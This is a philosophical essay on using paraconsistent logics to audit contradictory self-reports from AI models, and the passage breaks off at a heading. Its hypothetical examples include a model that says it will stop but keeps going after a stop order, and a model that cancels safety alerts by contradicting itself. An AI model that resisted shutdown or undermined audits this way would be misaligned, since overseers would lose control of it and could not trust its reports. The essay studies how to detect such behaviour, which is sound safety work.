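Entry i in the register is the claim that the model intends to continue after an order to stop. In this variation, the model reports that it will stop, and its written plan ends at the order, but it continues in eight out of ten test trials. The plan counts against i, while the behaviour counts in its favour. If plans and behaviour are both criteria for having an intention, i might be a glut, much as a party might be both left wing and not left wing.

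Priest's remarks on belief give this some support. He connects believing something with several kinds of behaviour, including stating it, agreeing with others who state it and using it as a premise, and a person could do some of these without the others. But he thinks that while a person can certainly believe a statement and also believe its negation, it is "much more dubious" that a person could both believe something and not believe it. A dialetheist about intentions needs a case of the second kind. A model that intends to stop and also intends to continue has conflicting intentions, which we can describe consistently. For i to be a glut, the model would have to both intend to continue and not intend to continue.

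There are good independent reasons for a split here too. The written plan is probably the better guide to what the model will say next, and the trials to what it will do. People already make this distinction about each other, for example when they say that a friend promises to give up smoking but won't. The two findings then become "its stated plan is to stop" and "it tends to continue", which are consistent. This leaves open which of them is the intention, as Priest could object, but an operator deciding whether to intervene can act on the second finding without settling what "intend" means for an AI model.

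### Ruling things out

In LP, the register entails only that either someone must alert an operator or i is a glut. To conclude that someone must alert an operator, the auditor has to rule out the glut, and several critics argue that a dialetheist cannot rule out anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a version of this objection that Terence Parsons published in 1990. If one person asserts A and Priest replies "not A", they may not disagree, since Priest might think that both are true. Saying "A is not true" does not help, because a dialetheist can accept both that and A. Likewise, an auditor who reports "not c" has not told a dialetheist colleague that c is ruled out.

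Greg Littmann and Keith Simmons object that when someone calls a sentence both true and not true, the second half of the claim seems to take back the first. Priest replies that a negation adds information and does not cancel what came before it.

Priest's main answer to Parsons is that denying a statement is different from asserting its negation. To deny a statement c is to express one's rejection of it, and rejecting c means positively refusing to believe it. Someone who asserts "not c" may leave open that c is also true, but someone who denies c does not. People can accept both a statement and its negation, but Priest thinks they cannot both accept and reject the same statement. They may also do neither. For example, a statistician who has just formulated a hypothesis neither accepts nor rejects it, and may later reject it without accepting any particular alternative.

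Listeners can also usually take a bare "no" to exclude c, because a speaker who thinks that c is both true and false should not answer that way. The answer would be true but misleading, as when someone with two brothers and a sister is asked about siblings and mentions only the brothers. Priest adds that classical logicians can't force consistency on anyone either. A classical logician who asserts "not c" can still go on to assert c, and the only consequence is being committed to everything.

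That penalty matters more for a program than for a person, because without it a solver has no error to report. Denial is also hard to recognise in a model's output. According to Priest, whether "no" is a denial or the assertion of a negation depends on what the speaker intends, and listeners work this out from context, tone of voice or gestures such as banging a fist on the table. An auditor reading a log has only the text, and the model's intentions may be what the auditor is investigating.

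The auditor's own denials are less of a problem. Priest proposes that if it is rational to accept "A or B" and rational to reject A, it is rational to accept B. An auditor who rejects "i and not i", because gluts are rare and nothing suggests one here, can therefore accept that someone must alert an operator.

Peña (1996), in *Graham Priest's `Dialetheism'*, objects that this use of denial leaves rejection as an unexplained basic notion that no one can express by asserting a sentence. Peña also accepts true contradictions, but prefers degrees of truth and a second, stronger negation meaning "not at all", for which disjunctive syllogism is valid. Priest has reason to resist this negation. If the T-scheme applies without restriction, "This sentence is not at all true" produces a contradiction involving the stronger negation, and everything follows from such a contradiction.

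Stewart Shapiro's objection is more practical. A speaker denies a whole statement, so denial cannot occur inside an "if". Someone who wants to say "if Karl is mistaken, then ..." needs a sentence that rules out Karl's being right. Priest answers that "Karl is mistaken" is that sentence, and that no wording can guarantee that it behaves consistently. This answer may be enough for a philosopher, but a register consists largely of if-then rules. For example, the rule "if the model cannot read outside files, skip the access review" is safe only if "the model cannot read outside files" rules out that it can. If the register contained both answers and the conditional obeyed modus ponens, the auditor would skip the review of a model that had also reported having access.

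Other philosophers question whether acceptance and rejection exclude each other. Laura Goodship suggests that dialetheists would do better to accept and reject some statements at once. David Ripley suggests that they should sometimes assert and deny the same thing, even though he considers this incoherent. The auditor's reasoning for the alert relies on rejection to rule out a possibility, so either proposal would weaken it.

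Beall has proposed that, instead of using denial for this purpose, people add a rule for each statement they take to be consistent. Under the rule, that statement and its negation together entail everything. If the auditor adds such a rule for i, the alert follows, because either someone must alert an operator or i is a glut, in which case everything follows, including the alert. A program can apply this rule without information about speakers' intentions. But if the model later tells another user that it does not mean to continue after an order to stop, the register will again entail that the server room is flooded.

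## The view that both answers are only recorded information

An auditor can record both answers about file access without believing that both are true. The log shows that the model said yes to one user and no to another, and these two entries are consistent whatever the model can do. On this view, the value "both true and false" describes the information the register has received about c and leaves open whether c is true. Belnap (1977), in *How a computer should think*, worked out a logic on this basis two years before Priest published LP.

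### Belnap's computer

The American philosopher Nuel Belnap imagined a computer that answers questions from its database and from what it can deduce. Several people enter simple statements and label each one true or false. They are generally trustworthy, but none of them is always right, and one person may label as true a statement that another labels as false. As Kapsner and Rivieccio (2023) explain in *The Value of the One Value*, this leaves four possibilities for each statement: the computer has received the label "true", the label "false", both labels or neither. If the model's answers are the only input, the simple statements in the register have these values:

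| Statement | Labelled true? | Labelled false? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| c (the model can read outside files) | Yes, by the first answer | Yes, by the second answer | Both |
| i (it means to continue after an order to stop) | Yes | No | True only |
| r (its access needs review) | No | No | Neither |
| a (someone must alert an operator) | No | No | Neither |
| h (the server room is flooded) | No | No | Neither |

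A statement that the model had denied and never affirmed would have the value "false only".

Compound statements get their labels under the same conditions as in the version of LP without numbers. "A and B" has the label "true" when both parts do, so the computer can hold more information than any one of its informants. In an example from Kapsner and Rivieccio, Anne reports rain in Amsterdam and Ben reports rain in Berlin, and the computer concludes that it is raining in both cities, although neither informant said so.

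The resulting logic is first-degree entailment (FDE). *New Essays on Belnap-Dunn Logic* (Omori and Wansing, 2019) traces it to Belnap's 1959 doctoral dissertation, which dealt with statements of the form "A entails B" where A and B contain only "and", "or" and "not". The four values came later, and J. Michael Dunn explained them in terms of truth and falsity.

Belnap called his values "epistemic" to distinguish them from truth itself. People may have entered false data into Belnap's computer, so a statement marked "true only" may still be false. For i, "true only" means that the model affirmed the statement and has not denied it. Likewise, "both" means that the register holds an affirmation and a denial of c, so assigning it does not require arguing, as a dialetheist must, that a contradiction is true. Omori and Wansing report that Belnap and Dunn firmly resist the idea that some statements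 really are both true and false.

### More true and better informed

Belnap ordered the four values in two ways. The truth order runs from "false only" at the bottom to "true only" at the top, with "both" and "neither" in between and unranked relative to each other. The information order runs from "neither" at the bottom to "both" at the top, with "true only" and "false only" in between.

In FDE, B follows from A when B's value is the same as or higher than A's in the order of truth, whatever values the simple statements have. Equivalently, B must have the label "true" whenever A does, so "true only" and "both" are the designated values.

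The order of information describes how the register changes over time. The statement c began at "neither", rose to "true only" with the first answer and reached "both" with the second. No further answer can change it, because the computer records which labels a statement has received and not how often. Even if the model denied having file access in another 99 conversations, c would still have the value "both". Compound statements can't lose labels either when more answers come in, so no conclusion ever has to be withdrawn. This is useful for a warning, but a mistaken answer also continues to have an effect until someone deletes it.

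When "or" joins the two middle values, a disputed statement and a statement about which there is no information combine to give one with the value "true only". An example is "c or h", which says that the model can read outside files or the server room is flooded. It has the label "true" because c does. It lacks the label "false" because both parts would need that label, and nobody has said anything about the server room. Belnap himself had noticed this problem, which Kapsner and Rivieccio call an old wound. Kapsner has proposed two additional values to deal with it, one of them for statements that are "contestedly true". Until auditors have something like these values, they should look for conflicts among the simple statements, since a compound statement can hide them.

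### When a model has given no answer

Removing "neither" from Belnap's four values produces LP. In a 1969 talk, first printed in Omori and Wansing's collection, Dunn had already described the interpretations that LP uses. He also considered dropping the requirement that every sentence be at least true or false, because he wanted a logic without irrelevant inferences. Under that requirement, "q or not q" holds in every situation and so follows from any contradiction, however unrelated.

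FDE is weaker than LP. Every LP interpretation is also an FDE interpretation, so whatever fails to follow in LP, including a (the alert to an operator), also fails to follow in FDE. Like Kleene's logic, FDE has no logical truths.

Unlike LP, FDE can represent the absence of an answer. Suppose that nobody has asked the model whether it can read the payroll file. In LP, the auditor can still conclude that it either can or cannot. This is reasonable as a claim about the model's access to the file, but wrong as a description of the log, which contains no answer. An auditor who has to give the statement one of LP's three values must invent an affirmation, a denial or a conflict. The difference matters in practice because an auditor who finds an answer missing can simply ask the question, but has to investigate a conflict.

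"Neither" still covers both questions nobody has asked and questions the model has refused to answer, and an auditor might find a refusal much more interesting. Basu (2026), in *How a computer might think*, instead takes this fourth value to mean "not known yet" and obtains logics in which it behaves differently from Belnap's "neither".

Belnap's scheme also assumes that sources only label a statement true or false. That may not hold if a company has a second AI model summarise the first model's logs and report one of the four values for each statement. Several such summaries could disagree, so an auditor's computer might receive any combination of the four values, which makes 2⁴, or 16, possibilities. If that computer reported to another, there would be 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Shramko and Wansing report in *Supplement to Truth Values* that the logic remains first-degree entailment however far the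 chain extends, so the auditor would not need new rules of inference.

### Keeping a statement and relying on it

Kapsner and Rivieccio accept Belnap's four values but reject his choice of designated values. Because "both" is designated, the computer can use a statement as a premise even though someone has labelled it false. They imagine a crude navigation device that displays three messages at a crossing: straight ahead is wrong, turning left is wrong, and turning left is correct. A sensible driver would look for a paper map or ask a pedestrian rather than turn left on this advice.

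Kapsner and Rivieccio therefore designate only "true only", and call the result exactly true logic. Disjunctive syllogism is valid in this logic. If i has the value "true only", "not i" has the value "false only", so the auditor's rule "not i or a" cannot be "true only" unless a is. Explosion is also valid, for the same reason as in Kleene's logic. In an interview they discuss, Belnap agreed that the validity of explosion was a drawback. They reply that the meaning of the values should determine which ones are good enough to rely on, and that wanting a paraconsistent logic is not a reason to rely on disputed information.

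This view is convincing as advice about what to act on. An auditor could store both answers about c, use neither as a premise, and reason from the other three entries, which gives the alert without the flood. But classical logic would give the same results from those three entries, so the benefit comes from labelling the entries, not from the non-classical logic.

The policy also has a safety weakness, because a model could cancel an alert about its own intentions merely by contradicting itself. If the model later tells another user that it does not intend to continue after an order to stop, i changes from "true only" to "both", and the auditor can no longer use it. Ignoring disputed information is usually prudent for drivers, but it may be the riskier choice for an auditor when the information is a warning.

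### Evidence and settled statements

In *An epistemic approach to paraconsistency*, the logicians Walter Carnielli and Abilio Rodrigues connect the four possibilities to evidence, by which they mean reasons for believing something. They interpret "A holds" as "there is evidence that A is true" and "not A holds" as "there is evidence that A is false". There may be evidence of one kind, of both kinds or of neither. For example, two reliable doctors may give incompatible diagnoses, or two reliable witnesses may contradict each other on a crucial point in a case. There are then reasons for believing each side, though only one side is true.

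Carnielli and Rodrigues's basic system contains the inferences that preserve evidence. For example, evidence that A is false is also evidence that "A and B" is false. Evidence for A and evidence for "not A" are together evidence for the contradiction "A and not A". They regard such a contradiction as "an indication that something is wrong and should be fixed". They also prove that a compound statement can be contradictory only if at least one of its simple parts is, so an auditor can always trace a conflict to particular simple statements.

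The system has its own conditional, which obeys modus ponens and does not mean "not A, or B". If the auditor rewrites the two rules with this conditional, the register supports both r and a but not h. Here r means only that there is evidence that the access needs review, and a means only that there is evidence that someone must alert an operator. Evidence is probably enough for a precaution that takes little effort, such as an alert, but it is not enough for every rule. A rule to skip the review if the model cannot read outside files would also apply, because the second answer is evidence that it cannot. The auditor would then have evidence both for holding the review and for skipping it.

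Modus tollens still fails with the new conditional. Evidence for B is enough to establish "if A then B", whatever A is. If there is also evidence against B, both premises of modus tollens hold, but there may be no evidence against A.

Carnielli and Rodrigues then extend the system to the logic of evidence and truth by adding a marker, written as a small circle in front of a statement. Informally, it means that someone has conclusively established whether the statement is true. Two classical principles hold again for a marked statement. The statement and its negation together entail everything, and any conclusion that follows from each of them separately follows outright. As a result, disjunctive syllogism works again for that statement. The marker on A together with A means that A is true, and the marker on A together with "not A" means that A is false. A true contradiction would therefore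 entail everything, so the system excludes dialetheism while allowing conflicting evidence.

The marker cannot be derived from unmarked statements. Whether something is settled depends on facts outside the logic, such as the result of a test of the model's file access. If an engineer runs the test and finds that the model can read outside files, the auditor may mark c, but has to delete the second answer first, because the marker, c and "not c" would together entail every statement. According to Carnielli and Rodrigues, conclusive evidence cancels any evidence against it, and people immediately reject later information that contradicts an established truth. Beall's rule for consistent statements carries the same risk, but the marker comes with guidance about when to use it. The guidance is less helpful for i, since it is hard to say what test would conclusively establish what a model intends.

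In *Remarks on the epistemic interpretation of paraconsistent logic*, Lo Guercio and Szmuc (2018) object that people faced with conflicting evidence ought to suspend judgement. They argue that Carnielli and Rodrigues are committed to a controversially permissive view of what evidence justifies people in believing. But the original paper distinguishes evidence from belief, so someone can know of evidence for a statement and still not believe it. Rodrigues and Carnielli later clarified their notion of evidence in *On Barrio, Lo Guercio, and Szmuc on logics of evidence and truth*, which replies to this and other criticisms. The objection has little force against an auditor who only keeps records, because the auditor can suspend judgement about c and leave both answers in the register. It has more force against acting on everything the register supports.

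### Asking a model to verify and to refute

Allen and colleagues have built a working version of Belnap's computer in which a language model supplies the information. For each simple statement, one prompt tests whether the model can verify it, and a separate prompt tests whether the model can refute it. The two verdicts together determine the statement's value, which is "both" if the model can verify and also refute it. The model could not verify the claim that America was discovered in 1492, because people had reached the continent earlier, or refute it, because the claim is correct as a description of European exploration.

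The researchers tested this procedure on two sets of 400 questions with proposed answers, half of them correct. One set came from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, and the other from SimpleQA, which has short factual questions. They used three larger models (Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and three smaller ones from the same families, each with three styles of prompt. For comparison, they asked each model in a single question whether each proposed answer was true or false.

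A result of "both" or "neither" counted as an abstention. The scores below are macro-F1 scores, which average performance on correct and incorrect answers, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Questions and models | Score with two prompts | Share not abstained on | Score with one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, larger models | 0.699 | 58.9% | 0.633 |
| GPQA, smaller models | 0.608 | 50.4% | 0.559 |
| SimpleQA, larger models | 0.736 | 58.4% | 0.657 |
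| SimpleQA, smaller models | 0.624 | 49.9% | 0.570 |

Using two prompts raised the score by 0.062 on average, but it also meant abstaining on about 46% of the questions. The comparison favours the two prompts because the single prompt required a verdict on every question, including the hard ones. Almost any sensible way of skipping hard questions would raise a score. The two prompts also used about twice as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process) and took between 2.6 and 3 times as long.

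The reasons for abstaining are more informative than the scores. About 30% of all verdicts were "both", for larger and smaller models alike. "Neither" made up about 11% of verdicts from the larger models and 20% from the smaller ones. Allen and colleagues point out that a program could treat the two cases differently, since "both" suggests that the model has conflicting information and "neither" suggests that it lacks information. An ordinary confidence score does not distinguish them.

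The system feeds these values into a reasoner based on analytic containment, a paraconsistent relative of FDE that also allows statements to be neither true nor false. Allen and colleagues prove that the reasoner is sound and complete, meaning it can derive a conclusion from a finite set of premises exactly when the conclusion follows from them in this logic. The proof requires the system to store the model's first pair of verdicts on each statement and reuse it. The fixed verdicts then amount to one ordinary interpretation of the logic, and a suitable store of verdicts can reproduce any ordinary interpretation, so the existing proofs for the logic also apply to the reasoner.

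This theorem would hold even if coin tosses had filled the store, and Allen and colleagues say plainly that it does not concern the quality of the model's judgements. Storing the first verdicts is also awkward for self-reports. The two users in the example asked about file access in separate conversations, and a system that kept reusing its first verdict would never detect that a later answer had changed. Someone can clear a stored verdict and ask again, but the program then replaces the old verdict without recording a conflict.

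To demonstrate the whole system, the researchers gave it 28 general rules and 200 facts about medicines. Some of the rules were deliberately wrong, such as one stating that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, are not addictive. The program derived 712 statements, and GPT-4o checked each of them. The rules conflicted with GPT-4o's verdicts in 92 cases, including one for each of the 25 opioids that the rules had implied were not addictive. A classical reasoner could have derived any statement from these conflicts, but this program kept working and identified the disputed statements. The run took under 13 minutes, almost all of it spent waiting for the language model. The example was artificial, but an auditor would want a similar list of disputed statements.

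All of these tests covered facts about the world, such as historical dates and the effects of drugs, rather than the models' own capabilities or intentions. The models tested are also well behind today's best. Someone could use the same pair of prompts for "you can read files outside your folder" and compare the verdicts with the system's permissions, but there would be no comparable way to check the verdicts on "you mean to continue after an order to stop".

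### Two answers from one source

Belnap assumed that several people supply the computer's information, and Carnielli and Rodrigues's examples involve two doctors and two witnesses, but the register has one model that answered twice. Disagreement between two reliable doctors suggests that the case is difficult. But if one doctor diagnoses measles on Monday and rules it out on Tuesday with no new information, the natural conclusion is that the doctor is unreliable. Recording both diagnoses as evidence seems to give the doctor too much credit.

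Allen and colleagues' results illustrate the difference. In the medicines example, the conflicts arose between two separate sources, rules written by people and a model's verdicts. In the benchmark tests, the model was the only source, and the frequency of "both" depended heavily on the model. On SimpleQA with one style of prompt, the GPT models could both verify and refute 59% of the proposed answers, compared with 19.6% for the Claude models. The questions were the same, so the amount of evidence on each side cannot explain the difference. Some models may tend to find support for whatever the prompt asks them to establish, in which case "both" describes the model's response to a pair of prompts more than its knowledge of the subject.

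The lack of independence also affects undisputed entries. In Belnap's computer, one person's mistake is no reason to distrust what someone else entered. But the model that contradicted itself about c is also the only source for i. Belnap's values do not reflect this, so i remains "true only" however often the model contradicts itself about other things.

The best reply is that the logic never needed independent sources. The value "both" means that the register contains an affirmation and a denial, whether they came from two people or from one model. A statement that has been affirmed and never denied has the value "true only", however many times a source has affirmed it. Independence matters at the next stage, when the auditor decides what to believe, whichever logic governs the register. Suppose that two independent sources are each right 80% of the time. If both say yes, the odds in favour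 of c increase by a factor of 16 (0.8 × 0.8 divided by 0.2 × 0.2), but if the second merely repeats the first, they increase by a factor of only 4.

Conflicts within one source are also evidence about that source. If a model answers yes-or-no questions wrongly 10% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will contradict itself on 18% of the questions that an auditor asks twice (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). The auditor can estimate the error rate from the observed share of conflicts, and adjust the weight of undisputed entries such as i. This estimate is likely to be too low, because a model that repeats a mistake produces no conflict.

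This reply works only if the register records more than Belnap's four values. It must also record which model gave each answer, when, and the wording of the question, which may affect the answer. Omori and Wansing's collection includes a logic by Igor Sedlár and Ondrej Majer that tracks the sources of inconsistent information and which of those sources are compatible. An auditor who did the same would record that the model affirmed c to the first user and denied it to the second. These two records do not contradict each other, but the auditor still needs a way to infer from them what the model can do.

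## The view that the answers belong to separate contexts

If the register records which user received each answer, the auditor can try to reason from each answer separately. A frame is the wording, format and role in which someone asks a model a question. On this view, each answer may make sense in its own frame, and the mistake is to combine them into the single claim that the model both can and cannot read files outside its folder.

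The American philosopher David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), developed this idea in two ways, only one of which leads to LP. He wrote that nothing could be literally both true and false, but conceded that he could not defend this against Priest, because Priest had questioned so much that no undisputed premises were left to argue from.

### Truth on some disambiguation

Strictly speaking, an ambiguous sentence is neither true nor false, but each of its possible meanings is one or the other. Lewis therefore asks whether a sentence is true "on some disambiguation". Being true on all disambiguations corresponds to LP's value 1, being false on all of them to 0, and being true on some and false on others to 0.5. If the operating system would let the model open outside files but the company's rules forbid it, then c is true in one sense of "can" and false in the other, so it has the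 value 0.5.

LP's rules for compound statements fit this reading only if a word may change its meaning within a sentence. Lewis points out that people allow this all the time, as when Scrooge walks along the bank on his way to the bank. Similarly, "the model can read those files and it cannot" is true if the first half is about the operating system and the second about the rules. So this version of the idea lets the auditor combine the two answers, as LP does. Lewis reports that, for statements built from "and", "or" and "not", the inferences that preserve truth on some disambiguation are exactly LP's.

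This view gives LP a use that doesn't require true contradictions. Disjunctive syllogism fails because it permits equivocation. "The model can open the files or the server room is flooded" is true because the operating system would let the model open the files, and "The model can't open the files" is true because the rules forbid it. Anyone who concludes from these that the server room is flooded has switched from one sense of "can" to the other.

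Logic teachers usually recommend removing all ambiguity before reasoning. Lewis imagines a pessimist who replies that nobody ever finishes, because ambiguity is everywhere. Lewis answers that nobody needs to finish, because classical reasoning is safe once every statement is either true on all its remaining disambiguations or false on all of them.

That standard makes LP's refusal to derive the alert easier to understand. The model's answer i and the auditor's rule might use "means to continue" in different senses, such as a stated plan and a tendency. If the model both plans to continue and tends to, i is true in both senses and the alert follows. If only one is true, the auditor has to find out whether it is the one the rule is about. The auditor can decide what the words mean in the rule, but that doesn't settle what they meant in the model's answer.

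### Beliefs in fragments

Lewis's other suggestion does prevent statements from being combined. He used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He believed each of these but never their conjunction, because his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments that he used in different situations. The beliefs about the street's direction and the railway's direction were in different fragments, and the belief that the two were parallel was in both.

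In such a system, something counts as true if it is true according to at least one fragment. Lewis was inclined to think that people can use all of classical logic within a fragment and go wrong only by mixing fragments. The result is not LP, because "c and not c" belongs to no fragment even when "c" belongs to one and "not c" to another.

A model's self-reports might be divided in a similar way, but the register does not show where the divisions lie. The model gave c in one conversation and "not c" in another. The answer about stopping may have come from a third, and the two rules come from the auditor. Logicians have proposed several ways to divide such a collection, and they lead to different conclusions about both the review and the alert.

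### One world for each speaker

The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski presented *A propositional calculus for inconsistent deductive systems* in Toruń in March 1948. He had in mind discussions in which each participant is consistent but some contradict others. De Martin Polo's *Discussive Logic* quotes his advice to read each statement with a silent reservation, such as "for a certain admissible meaning of the terms used". He also suggested the reservation that the statement is one participant's opinion.

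His logic represents a discussion as a set of worlds, each a consistent description of how someone takes things to be. A statement holds in the discussion if it is true in at least one world, and a conclusion follows if it holds in every discussion where all the premises hold. Suppose c is true in the world of the first conversation and false in the world of the second, and h is false in both. Then c and "not c" both hold but h does not, so explosion fails. But "c and not c" is true in neither world, so it does not hold. Inferring a conjunction from its two parts, which is valid in LP, is therefore invalid here for the ordinary "and".

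The auditor's rules do not yet yield any conclusions. "Not c or r" can hold just because "not c" is true in the second world, even if r is false everywhere. The alert does not follow either, because the rule "not i or a" could hold in a world where the model does not mean to continue. The premises do not exclude such a world, although nobody has described one.

Jaśkowski wanted a logic rich enough for practical inference, so he added a conditional that means "if some participant says A, then B". If the auditor rewrites the review rule in this form, the rule has to hold in at least one world. Since someone has said c, r is true in that world and so holds in the discussion. The alert follows in the same way, but the flood does not. However, as with Carnielli and Rodrigues's conditional, a rule to skip the review would also apply.

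Rules with two conditions need more care. Suppose a rule calls for a block if the model can both read outside files and send email to strangers. The model tells the first user that it can read outside files and a third user that it can send email to strangers. The two reports are consistent, and together they describe a way to leak documents. But with the ordinary "and", the rule does not apply, because the reports come from separate worlds. Jaśkowski (1949) later added a second kind of "and", in which "A and B" means "A, and some participant says B". With this "and", the rule applies. The auditor can also combine c with "not c" without every other statement following from them.

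Omori (2025), in *The Disjunction-Free Fragment of D2 is Three-Valued*, found a close connection between LP and Jaśkowski's logic, usually called D2. Without "or", D2 needs only three values, which can stand for "true in every world", "the worlds disagree" and "false in every world". The first two are designated, and negation has the same table as in LP. The special conditional takes the value of its second part whenever its first part is designated, so modus ponens is valid.

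This gives an auditor another way to understand LP's middle value, but the correspondence fails when "or" is included. If two conversations disagree about c, "c or not c" is true in both, but LP's table gives it the middle value. With "or", no finite number of truth values is enough for D2.

### The largest consistent parts

In 1970 Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed dividing premises by consistency instead of by speaker. A maximal consistent subset is a consistent selection of the premises to which no further premise can be added without producing an inconsistency. The register has two:

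- c, "not c or r", i, and "not i or a"
- "not c", "not c or r", i, and "not i or a"

The auditor can reason classically from each subset. The first yields the review (r) and the alert (a). The second yields only the alert, because "not c" already satisfies the review rule. Neither yields the flood (h). This result is close to what was originally wanted by the auditor, who does not have to rewrite the rules.

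*A Strengthening of the Rescher–Manor Consequence Relations* (Batens, 2003) distinguishes several standards for accepting a conclusion. A "weak" consequence follows from at least one of the subsets, and a "strong" consequence follows from all of them. Weak consequences may contradict each other, as c and "not c" do here. The weak standard seems reasonable for taking precautions, and the strong one for relaxing them. The auditor would then carry out the review because one subset supports it, but would skip a review only if both subsets supported skipping it.

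Another standard uses only the largest subsets. If the auditor counts repeated answers separately, and the model has denied having file access 99 times and affirmed it once, the subset with the denials is larger and the review no longer follows. This method resembles a vote, but all the votes come from one model, and the result depends on how often people happened to ask in each way.

Batens also warns that the results depend heavily on how someone writes down the premises. Suppose the second user's conversation included the answer about stopping, and a clerk logged it as the single entry "not c, and i". The information is the same as before, but the subset containing c must now leave out the whole entry, including i. The alert then follows from only one of the two subsets, so the disagreement about files has weakened a warning about something else because of how the clerk grouped the answers.

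Batens's remedy is to accept the part of a contested statement that nobody has disputed. If one participant says "p and q" and another denies only p, we can sensibly conclude that everyone implicitly agrees on q. Applying this to the combined entry restores i, and with it the alert. The reasoning relies on the custom that people in meetings object to what they disagree with. A model that was not asked about stopping in the first conversation had no occasion to object, so its silence there is not agreement. The remedy is still useful for warnings, because an auditor would want to act on an undisputed report anyway.

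### Every way of dividing the register

The Canadian logicians Ray Jennings and Peter Schotch started instead from the question of what an inference should preserve. In *The Preservation of Coherence*, they argue that preserving truth is of little interest when the premises contradict each other, and propose preserving something else. Brown (2024) gives two mottoes for their approach: "Find something you like about your premises and preserve it" and "Don't make things worse".

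They preserve the level of a set of premises, which is the smallest number of consistent parts into which it can be divided. A consistent set has level 1. The register has level 2, because c and "not c" must be in different parts and two parts are enough. If a model gave three different dates for its own release, those answers would have level 3. A register with a hundred pairs of contradictory answers about unrelated matters also has level 2, since each part can contain one answer from each pair, so the level does not measure the number of contradictions.

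The premises "force" a conclusion if, however someone divides them into that smallest number of consistent parts, at least one part classically entails it. The register does not force the alert, as this division shows:

- Part 1: c; i
- Part 2: "not c"; "not c or r"; "not i or a"

Part 1 contains the report that the model means to continue, but no rule about what to do. Part 2 contains the rule but not the report, so neither part entails a. Neither entails r, because the review rule is in the same part as "not c". The register forces each of its own entries and does not force arbitrary sentences, but it also does not force a or r, the two conclusions an auditor might act on.

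In LP, the alert does not follow even when the register contains no contradiction. Forcing agrees with classical logic at level 1, so the alert does follow, but only until the model contradicts itself about file access. A model could therefore disable an alert about its intentions by giving two conflicting answers about anything, which seems a serious defect in a safety tool.

The auditor could repair it by requiring every part to contain both rules, since they are the auditor's own and nobody disputes them. Any part containing i would then entail a, and any part containing c would entail r. This repair has the same disadvantage as Jaśkowski's conditional, because a rule for skipping the review would also apply.

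Makaś (2017), in *A Certain Version of Preservationism*, worries about the opposite problem, that forcing permits too much. Suppose one entry reads "the model has a file tool and can read outside files", another reads "the model has a file tool and cannot read outside files", and a rule requires logging if the model has a file tool. The rule may be in the same part as either entry, and the register forces the logging in both cases. Makaś finds it counterintuitive that the conclusion should rest on mutually contradictory premises in different divisions. His stricter relation uses only premises that stay together in every division. But both entries include the claim that the model has a file tool, and the rule needs only that claim, so an auditor has little reason to give up the conclusion. The stricter relation also cannot recover the alert, because i and its rule do not always stay together.

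The methods also treat a contradiction within a single answer differently, for example if a model tells one user, "I can read those files and I cannot", and the auditor adds this to the register as one entry.

| Method | Review (r) | Alert (a) | After adding "c and not c" as one entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP (truth on some disambiguation) | No | No | Nothing new follows |
| Discussive logic, original rules | No | No | Everything follows |
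| Discussive logic, Jaśkowski's conditional | Yes | Yes | Everything follows |
| At least one maximal consistent subset | Yes | Yes | No change, since no subset includes it |
| Every maximal consistent subset | No | Yes | No change, since no subset includes it |
| Forcing | No | No | Everything follows |

### Letting some information across

Complete separation is sometimes too strict. In 2004, Priest and Bryson Brown proposed a method called chunk and permeate that lets chosen information pass between the parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the early calculus, in which infinitely small quantities had to be both zero and not zero. To find the rate at which x² grows, a mathematician increases x by an infinitely small amount d and divides the change in x² by d. This gives (2xd + d²)/d, which simplifies to 2x + d only if d is not zero. The mathematician then treats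 d as zero and obtains 2x. In chunk and permeate, these two steps belong to separate chunks, and the result 2x + d passes from the first to the second without the statement that d is not zero.

In general, the user divides the premises into consistent chunks and specifies which statements may pass from each chunk to each of the others. The user derives the classical consequences in every chunk, passes on the permitted ones, and repeats this until nothing new appears. The conclusions are the statements that end up in one chunk chosen in advance.

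For the register, c and the review rule could form one chunk, "not c" a second, and i and the alert rule a third, from which the auditor also reads the conclusions. If only r may enter the third chunk, the auditor obtains both the review and the alert, but not every other statement. If c and "not c" may both enter it, everything follows. The method therefore depends on choosing well what to let through, and logic alone does not determine that choice. An auditor might let through conclusions that call for precautions and keep back those that relax them. That policy is sensible, but it rests on a judgement about risk and does not show which answer is correct.

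### One model in every context

Jaśkowski's participants are different people, and *Variations on Jaśkowski's discursive logic* relates his approach to autonomous systems in which reasoning is distributed. In the file example, however, one model answered both users, with the same permissions and the same weights (the numbers, set by training, that govern its behaviour). The way a user phrases a question does not affect whether the operating system opens a file. If "can" has the same sense in both answers, one of them is wrong, even if they are assigned to separate contexts.

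Separate contexts work better for role-play, where a model may say that a fictional character has abilities the model denies having itself. These two statements do not contradict each other, just as answers from sessions with different tools do not, so this case needs no special logic. The methods for separating contexts are most useful when an auditor has to act before knowing whether two answers concern the same thing.

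A model's behaviour can vary with the frame even when its weights and permissions stay the same. It might open outside files when asked to act as a system administrator and refuse when asked plainly. "The model opens outside files" is then true in one frame and false in another, much as a person may be talkative at home and quiet at work. But if "can" means that the model succeeds in at least one frame, a single success makes "the model can open outside files" true in every frame, even if the model answers "no" in some of them. A "yes" answer alone does not establish the claim, since the model may be wrong about itself.

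The separate-contexts view is probably most plausible for reports about intentions. The same weights might tend to produce a model that continues after an order to stop when it plays one role and obeys when it plays another, so a report about intentions may be correct only for the frame in which the model gave it. The auditor should then record the frame as part of the report. However, an operator still has to know which frame the model will be in when the order comes, and separating the reports does not provide that information.

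Lewis's own example shows how strict separation can keep mistakes hidden. His beliefs were in fragments, but Nassau Street ran in only one direction. When he brought the fragments together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest, so he had been wrong about both. He would not have found either mistake by reasoning only within each fragment.

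## The view that one of the answers must be given up

Lewis found both of his mistakes because he treated the conflict between his beliefs as a sign of error. Most engineers would treat the model's two answers the same way. If "can" has one sense and both users asked about the same deployment, the operating system either opens files outside the folder for the model or does not, so one answer is false. The auditor should then find the false answer and delete it.

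### Ordinary facts and useful alarms

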